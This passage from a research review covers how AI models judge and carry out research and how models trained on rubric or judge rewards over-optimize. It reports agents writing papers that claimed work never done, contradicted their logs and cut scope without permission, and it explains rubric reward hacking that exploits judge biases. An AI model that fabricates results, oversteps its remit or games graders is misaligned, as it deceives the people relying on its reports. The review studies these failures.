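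A fairer test of rubrics would have experts write criteria for each of the 45 questions, which nobody has done for TASTE. The existing result comes from using one general rubric for a whole field, which takes less work to write, and the benefit was small.

### Noticing a quality without giving it the right weight

The models did poorly partly because they didn't follow the rubric they were given. Its instructions were to concentrate on the ideas, because all the proposals answer their question well enough. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models often chose the one that answered it more directly. Among five leading models, this consideration decided 42 percent of the verdicts on such pairs, compared with 5 percent when the proposals answered different questions.

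When shown the question, Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs from different questions but only 31 percent of the 18 pairs that shared a question. All 19 models averaged 33 percent on the shared-question pairs, which is worse than chance. Researchers agreed with the labels on 82 percent of the same pairs.

Hiding the question raised the average to 47 percent. That removed the bias, but the models were still no better than chance at picking the better proposal. With only 18 pairs, these percentages are rough. The weakness still matters for training, because reinforcement learning usually compares several answers to the same question.

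The order of the proposals also affected the verdicts. Reversing the order changed the probability Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal by 25 points on average. But asking the same model again in the same order changed it by 16 points, so much of the apparent order effect was inconsistency. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though averaging over both orders had cancelled any preference for one position.

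To find out what the models valued, Baig and colleagues had them rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. They compared these ratings with the models' own choices and the researchers' choices. The table shows the range of correlations for five leading models.

| Quality, as rated by the model | Correlation with the model's choices | Correlation with the researchers' choices |
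|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

Models and researchers both tended to prefer the proposal that the model rated harder to carry out. The models also mostly chose the proposal they rated more important, but their importance ratings had little relation to the researchers' choices. The models' novelty ratings matched the researchers' choices fairly well but had almost no relation to the models' own choices.

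So the models' ratings contained useful information that their choices didn't reflect. Opus 4.8's novelty ratings correlated at 0.51 with the researchers' choices, and choosing the proposal it rated more novel might have beaten its actual accuracy of 55 percent. That rule comes from looking at the answers for these pairs, so it would need testing on new ones before anyone relied on it.

This also explains how a model can write useful criticism without being able to rank proposals. A critic only has to point out that an idea resembles earlier work or that an experiment would take too long, and the reader can decide how much that matters, whereas a judge has to decide that itself. Nie and colleagues found a similar difference with mathematical proofs, where the same model was much better at judging one suspected error than a whole proof.

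### Whole papers against a scientist's conditions

A model can be a poor judge of proposals and still carry out research well once someone has chosen the direction. *Into the Unknown* tests this with 15 unpublished follow-up projects that ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed for their own papers. One project is to replace a mathematical component of a quantum algorithm for simulating differential equations so that the algorithm needs less computation. Another is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum calculation can tolerate before its result becomes useless. About half of the projects are exploratory, like the second, with no single number to improve.

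An agent received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the project, and the conditions a successful paper had to meet. It could use the internet and had no time limit, and the experimenters restarted it up to five times if it stopped too early. Six of the projects came with eight powerful graphics processors. The agent had to submit a paper, its code and its experiment logs.

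The scientists' conditions formed the basis of two rubrics. Claude Opus 5 drafted these from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the project descriptions and rubrics. Each paper had to pass three checks:

- **Integrity:** the paper makes no false or untraceable claims, and its numbers match the logs.
- **Completeness:** the paper and code contain everything needed for grading.
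- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

Each check's score is the share of rubric items the paper passes. Under the main rule, a paper succeeds only if it passes every item on all three checks.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, spending about 14 hours on each, and none of the papers succeeded. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done, the paper didn't match its own code or experimental plan, or the numbers contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. The 21 papers that passed all fell short on completeness or sufficiency.

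The agents knew the conditions in advance, so hidden criteria didn't cause their failures. Their working records show that they checked their own results too leniently, rarely went back after taking a wrong path, and reduced the project's scope without permission.

The total of zero is less informative than it sounds, because the all-or-nothing rule counts a paper with one minor fault the same as a fabricated one. The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. With a 30-item rubric, a judge that wrongly failed 2 percent of items at random would reject 45 percent of flawless papers (1 − 0.98³⁰). The number of integrity failures is still hard to dismiss, because the same judge passed most of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

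But that judge was GPT-6 Astra itself. Astra may have written the most honest papers, or it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it makes as an author. A judge from another company would help tell which explanation is right.

GPT-6 Astra had an easier task as a judge than the one in TASTE. To check integrity, it could compare a number in the paper with a number in the logs, much as a judge with an answer key compares two answers. It didn't have to decide whether the project was worth doing, because a scientist had already decided that. GPT-6.2 Astra's poor score on TASTE is therefore little reason to distrust GPT-6 Astra's integrity checks.

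The rubric was useful here because it required the judge to trace each claim to its source, which makes it much easier to detect when a paper reports an experiment that never took place. A judge relying on an overall impression might have missed this, since such a paper can look excellent if it is well written and the reader doesn't open the logs.

### Other comparisons with human work

Human graders found AI work inadequate in another study besides the July 2026 one of two unpublished papers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index.

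Results for proposals have been more mixed. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the selection round for the real fellowship without telling the selectors. The team had picked them from 40 and lightly edited their style. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written either of them. The middling rank of the second proposal is weak evidence about the typical quality of the 40, because the team had hand-picked it.

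The team later had researchers compare human-written proposals, reworded to hide their origin, with proposals from a system like the one behind TASTE. Each kind won about half of the time. The two kinds may have been equally good, or the researchers may have been unable to tell good proposals from bad ones, which would also produce an even split. They agreed with one another only about half of the time. AI proposals written without the system also won about half of the time against those written with it. The researchers had neither discussed these proposals nor rated their confidence, the two steps that had raised agreement in TASTE.

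### Designing experiments and choosing questions

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a much more favourable result for AI, without using expert opinion as its standard. It measures how well models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem. Its eight open-ended tasks are typical of AI research and development, and each has a measurable score. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

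Sherburn measures skill by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. Someone who matches an expert with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. The baseline was the best human expert attempt on each task, and 24 experts took part. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43 percent as much compute as the experts, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. The 95 percent interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the experts' level.

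The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Model performance measured by final scores on the same tasks has doubled only about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

The findings of *TasteVal* and TASTE can both be right because the models do different tasks. In *TasteVal*, the problem is fixed, and a model that chooses a poor experiment sees the result and can try something else. In TASTE, the model has to predict from a page of text which project researchers would value, without feedback. A model can also beat the experts on *TasteVal*, but on TASTE any disagreement with the researchers' preferences counts as an error, even if the model is right.

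*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science when it compared AI research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. TASTE can't show whether the same division explains the models' low scores there, because the researchers' overall scores covered both the question and the approach.

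## Training models on rubric scores and on learned judgments

A judge that ranks finished plans fairly well can still be a poor source of reward. Its mistakes don't change the plans when it is used only for evaluation, but training on its grades makes the plans it overrates more common. Mistakes that were rare at the start can then come to determine most of the grades.

### How over-optimization happens

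Suppose a model writes three kinds of plan for experiments on lie detection, and a judge scores them. The judge correctly gives 50 points to ordinary plans and 60 to careful plans, which describe a proper control condition. Name-dropping plans, which list many controls without explaining how to run any of them, deserve 40 but get 70. At first only 1 percent of plans are name-dropping, so the judge scores the other 99 percent correctly.

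Suppose also that each round of training doubles a type of plan's share, relative to the others, for every ten extra points the judge gives it. The share of careful plans relative to ordinary ones then doubles each round, while the share of name-dropping plans relative to ordinary ones quadruples.

| Rounds of training | Careful plans | Name-dropping plans | Judge's average | True average | Correlation of judge's marks with true marks |
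|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% | 52.1 | 51.8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 44% | 9% | 56.3 | 53.5 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 48% | 40% | 62.8 | 50.8 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 23% | 76% | 67.4 | 44.7 | −0.92 |

Training improves true quality for two rounds because careful plans replace ordinary ones. Then the name-dropping plans take over, and true quality falls below its starting level while the judge's average score keeps rising. The judge stays fixed while training changes the plans, so testing it on plans from before training would not have revealed the problem.

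*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise largely averages out, but a model can earn more reward by appealing to a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers, without improving its work.

### Training a model to plan experiments

Ye and Benton measured this on their task of planning the best first experiment for an alignment project. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans and also served as the weak judge, while Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. Training directly on Opus's marks used about 100,000 graded plans and raised the marks by 18 points, which served as the upper bound.

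When the Haiku judge had only the grading instructions written for Opus, training on its marks recovered 39 percent of the gap, or about seven of the 18 points. Even this figure depended on the expert, because Opus graded samples every 50 to 100 steps and the result comes from the last checkpoint before Opus's marks began to fall.

Ye and Benton then tried to improve the judge with rubrics. Opus wrote each rubric after comparing its own critiques of ten plans with Haiku's. From ten rubrics, the team kept the three whose marks best matched Opus's on 960 plans, and averaged their marks to get the reward. Every 50 steps, Opus graded 100 new plans, and when its marks fell, it wrote new rubrics based on the plans the model was now producing.

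This recovered about 35 percent of the gap with one-thirtieth as many expert grades as direct training, so the rubrics did no better than the plain instructions. Most of the expert grades went into choosing between rubrics and watching for decline. New rubrics after the first round barely helped. Separate rubrics for each proposal brought no improvement, although each drew on only two to six expert critiques and the team didn't select the best ones.

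Fine-tuning worked much better. The Haiku judge learned to reproduce Opus's full written assessments, starting with 3,000 plans and adding 1,500 new ones every 250 steps. Training on this judge's marks recovered the whole gap with a tenth as many expert grades as direct training.

In a second setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote and judged short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The gap was 39 points.

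| Judge used for training | Gap recovered, experiment plans | Gap recovered, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model with the expert's instructions | 39% | 8% |
| Weak model with rubrics from expert feedback | about 35% | up to 35% |
| Weak model fine-tuned on full critiques | 100% | about 80% to 100% |

For the stories, fine-tuning recovered about 80 percent with as little as a twentieth of the expert grades that direct training needed, and 100 percent with a third. Rubrics also helped a lot, perhaps because Qwen was a poor judge without them. A general rubric may have given Haiku little information it didn't already have. If so, general rubrics will help more capable judges less.

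The correlation between a judge's marks and the expert's helped identify the better rubrics before training, but it did not reliably warn of falls in the expert's marks, which dropped in some later rounds while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton suggest that some faults, such as incoherence or excessive length, can ruin the outputs abruptly.

### Why critiques beat bare scores

For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a judge on Opus's marks alone, using as many examples as in their largest run with critiques. Each update brought this judge back into agreement with Opus, but over-optimization set in within 200 steps and the agreement collapsed again. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and marks.

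An expert's mark without a written reason has many possible explanations. If longer plans usually get higher marks, a judge trained on those marks can predict them fairly well by rewarding length, and a model trained on the judge's scores will then write longer plans. If the expert also gives a reason, such as that the plan can't separate lies from honest mistakes, the judge is much less likely to learn the wrong explanation.

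The judge trained on marks alone produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so part of their advantage may come from reasoning before grading. The team also didn't repeat the comparison with experiment plans.

New critiques also mattered. When the team retrained the story writer from scratch, the gap closed only with judges that had learned from later stories as well as the untrained model's.

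### What a simulated expert leaves untested

Full recovery in the planning task means that Opus gave the plans marks as high as direct training on its marks would have produced. No human expert graded the plans, and nobody carried out the experiments. Some of the 18 points may come from exploiting Opus's biases, since the team continued direct training until the outputs started to become too similar, then stopped it manually. Model judges performed weakly on TASTE, which is a reason to doubt that Opus judges experiments as an expert would.

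A human expert would probably also be harder to imitate than Opus. Opus's marks for the same story varied by only four or five points between readings, whereas TASTE's researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance before discussing the proposals. Haiku and Opus also come from the same developer, which may make Opus's critiques unusually easy for Haiku to learn from.

Human experts would also need 1,000 hours to write the first 3,000 critiques, at 20 minutes each, and more time for the updates. The results come from only one or two training runs per method. They suggest that fine-tuning a judge on critiques is the most promising of these methods, but don't show that it would work with real experts.

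### Rubrics that help, up to a point

Rubrics written for individual questions have done better in fields where the answers are known. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A stronger model turned each reference answer into a list of 7 to 20 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini used the list to grade 16 responses per question.

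The best version gave the judge the rubric and asked for one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on the same kind of mark given without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than a separate rubric for each question.

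In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues varied what the judge had during training on medical questions.

| Help for the judge | Trained model's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria without an official answer worked about as well here as an answer without criteria. Lin's examination study didn't test criteria alone. However, a capable model has enough medical knowledge to put much of the answer into a rubric unaided, which it can't do for an open research question.

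GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading would also have scored higher on HealthBench. GPQA avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

The concern about GPT-4o-mini was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and again with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, while three frontier models checked the verdicts. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply but the checkers' score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent under GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15 and 21 percent under GPT-OSS-120B.

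Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, saw claims in it that it didn't make, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific point.

Using a better judge in training didn't fix gaps in the rubrics. Even when GPT-OSS-120B graded responses during training, strong judges preferred the trained model's responses when they used the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Goel and colleagues' trained planner had a similar weakness in clarity and feasibility.

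### Slowing the decline

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the decline over a longer run. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and tested it on separate questions every 20 steps, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second grader. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 percent, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, Sonnet's score dropped 22 points from its peak. A fixed difference in strictness could explain the gap between the two graders' scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

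To counter this, they leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no trick earns a reward every time. Within a step, all responses to a question are still graded on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. With about half the criteria left out, Sonnet's average score late in training rose from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical ones.

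Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and barely changed the peak score. On medical questions, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 31.2 percent, slightly more than the average late in training when criteria were dropped. But finding the peak requires the better grader, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. The model writes some answers with the rubric in view, and the team compares how probable those answers are to the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric rewards. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the checkers' best score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Both approaches still need someone who knows what the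 rubric should contain.

### Partial credit on tasks that models usually fail

Another reason to train on rubrics is that they give partial credit. If every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward is zero for all of them, and training can't favour the attempt that came closest.

Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, show how large the difference can be. Spatial biology studies where different cells lie and different genes are active in a tissue. In each of 24 tasks, an agent received raw data and a scientific question, and had to reach a conclusion the team had confirmed by reanalysing the data. A program checked the final answer, and four model judges scored the agent's working against a rubric of key decisions, such as choosing the right comparison.

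Of 792 attempts, 5.9 percent passed the check. If every attempt had that chance of success, all eight attempts in a training group would fail 61 percent of the time (0.941⁸). The true figure would be higher because the successes clustered on a few tasks. By contrast, the average rubric score was above zero for 94.2 percent of attempts.

A less strict measure, based on repeated attempts at the same task, was above zero for 38.5 percent of attempts. Diks and colleagues call it the replicate pass rate, but it presumably gives credit for partly correct answers. If it counted only the 47 passes, it could be above zero for at most 47 groups of three, which is 141 attempts, or about 20 percent.

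The rubric scores correlated at only 0.36 with this measure, although the four judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with one another. A very high score was informative, since 34.2 percent of the top tenth of attempts by rubric score passed the check. In the middle of the range, higher scores didn't reliably go with more passes.

The scores also depended on which model had done the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes, eight out of 72, but its rubric scores averaged only 46.5 percent. GPT-5.4 passed half as often in the same software and averaged about 63 percent. All four judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also received the highest rubric scores. The judges may have favoured a familiar style, or these models may have done more of the work correctly before failing at the end.

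Diks and colleagues therefore use rubric scores to diagnose failures, not to replace checking the answer, and they trained no models on the scores. A combination may work best where some answers can be checked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study in which combining checked rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. In open research, only rubric rewards are available, and there is no way to find out whether their correlation with the truth is 0.36 or zero.

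### Learning a rubric from examples of good writing

Rubrics can themselves be learned through weak supervision. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), describes rubrics for paper writing learned from an easily obtained proxy label, based on the assumption that a section by a good human author is better than a model's replacement.

The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the two versions in both orders. The AI text won 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard rubric, which GPT-5.6 generated for each section, the AI text scored higher every time.

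The standard rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. Such rubrics reward an introduction that summarises the whole paper and penalise one that deliberately leaves details for later. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards completeness.

To correct it, Li and colleagues revised the instructions a model uses to write the rubrics. In each round, another model was given the score gap between the human and AI sections, along with the cases where the human sections lost, and proposed new instructions. The team used 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for validation. On those five, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind the AI sections to 2.76 points ahead. The new rubrics rewarded selectivity, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

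They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on such rubrics. After the first round of training, it scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, on a scale where human writing scores 10. On a second set, written to find its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, below the untrained model's 10.4. A second round of training fixed this. On a third set, held out of training, the final model scored 9.6 and the untrained model 8.4.

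In story writing, training raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2 but had another side effect, doubling the average sentence length from 13 words to 27. The human authors averaged 17. Adding a reward that a program calculates from features such as sentence length brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. The rubric scores had not reflected the change in sentence length in either direction. Training helped little on Wikipedia articles, raising the score from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9.

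There is little human evidence. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counted 38 human judgments behind the work, which Meta announced in September 2026. Authors made 18 of them on sections of their own papers and, according to Meta's full report, also made the other 20, on stories. Without knowing which model had written which text, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on papers and 19 to 1 on stories. This is good evidence that training improved the writing, at least to these readers' taste. But none of the judgments compared AI text with the expert originals, so they don't establish that the judges were wrong to prefer the AI sections.

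The assumption that the human version is better seems reasonable for well-written papers. It would be much weaker for research proposals, because the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study preferred human and AI work about equally often. A rubric trained to rank human proposals above AI ones might only detect whether a human or an AI wrote them.

### Which errors training tolerates

Some wrong rewards do surprisingly little harm. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The problems had known answers, so the team could deliberately weaken the rewards and still measure real performance.

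One test replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30 percent of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with none wrong. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70 percent wrong. Performance suffered at 50 percent for Llama, and for Qwen on graph puzzles.

Rewards that the models generated for themselves were much less reliable. Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single output. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

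A likely reason is that the wrong answers in the first test differed from question to question, so no single habit could earn the false rewards. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get full marks on every question by always giving the same answer. A judge that favours long lists of controls is more like this second case, because a model can raise its score on any proposal by listing more controls. A judge's error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether it is safe to train on.

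Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences between models to what each had already learned. With only eight training examples in mathematics, Llama reached nearly its maximum reward in 55 steps, often through reasoning that didn't support its answers. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and improved much more on new problems. After the team trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and on worked solutions, the model learned from all three kinds of weak reward: few examples, wrong answers and its own majority vote.

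Weak rewards thus seem to work mainly by drawing out abilities a model already has, which is also the hope behind weak-to-strong training. A model that already understands why an experiment needs a particular control might learn to include it even from an unreliable judge. But these models had at most eight billion parameters and every task had a definite answer, so we don't know how much error in the rewards a model could tolerate while learning to plan research.
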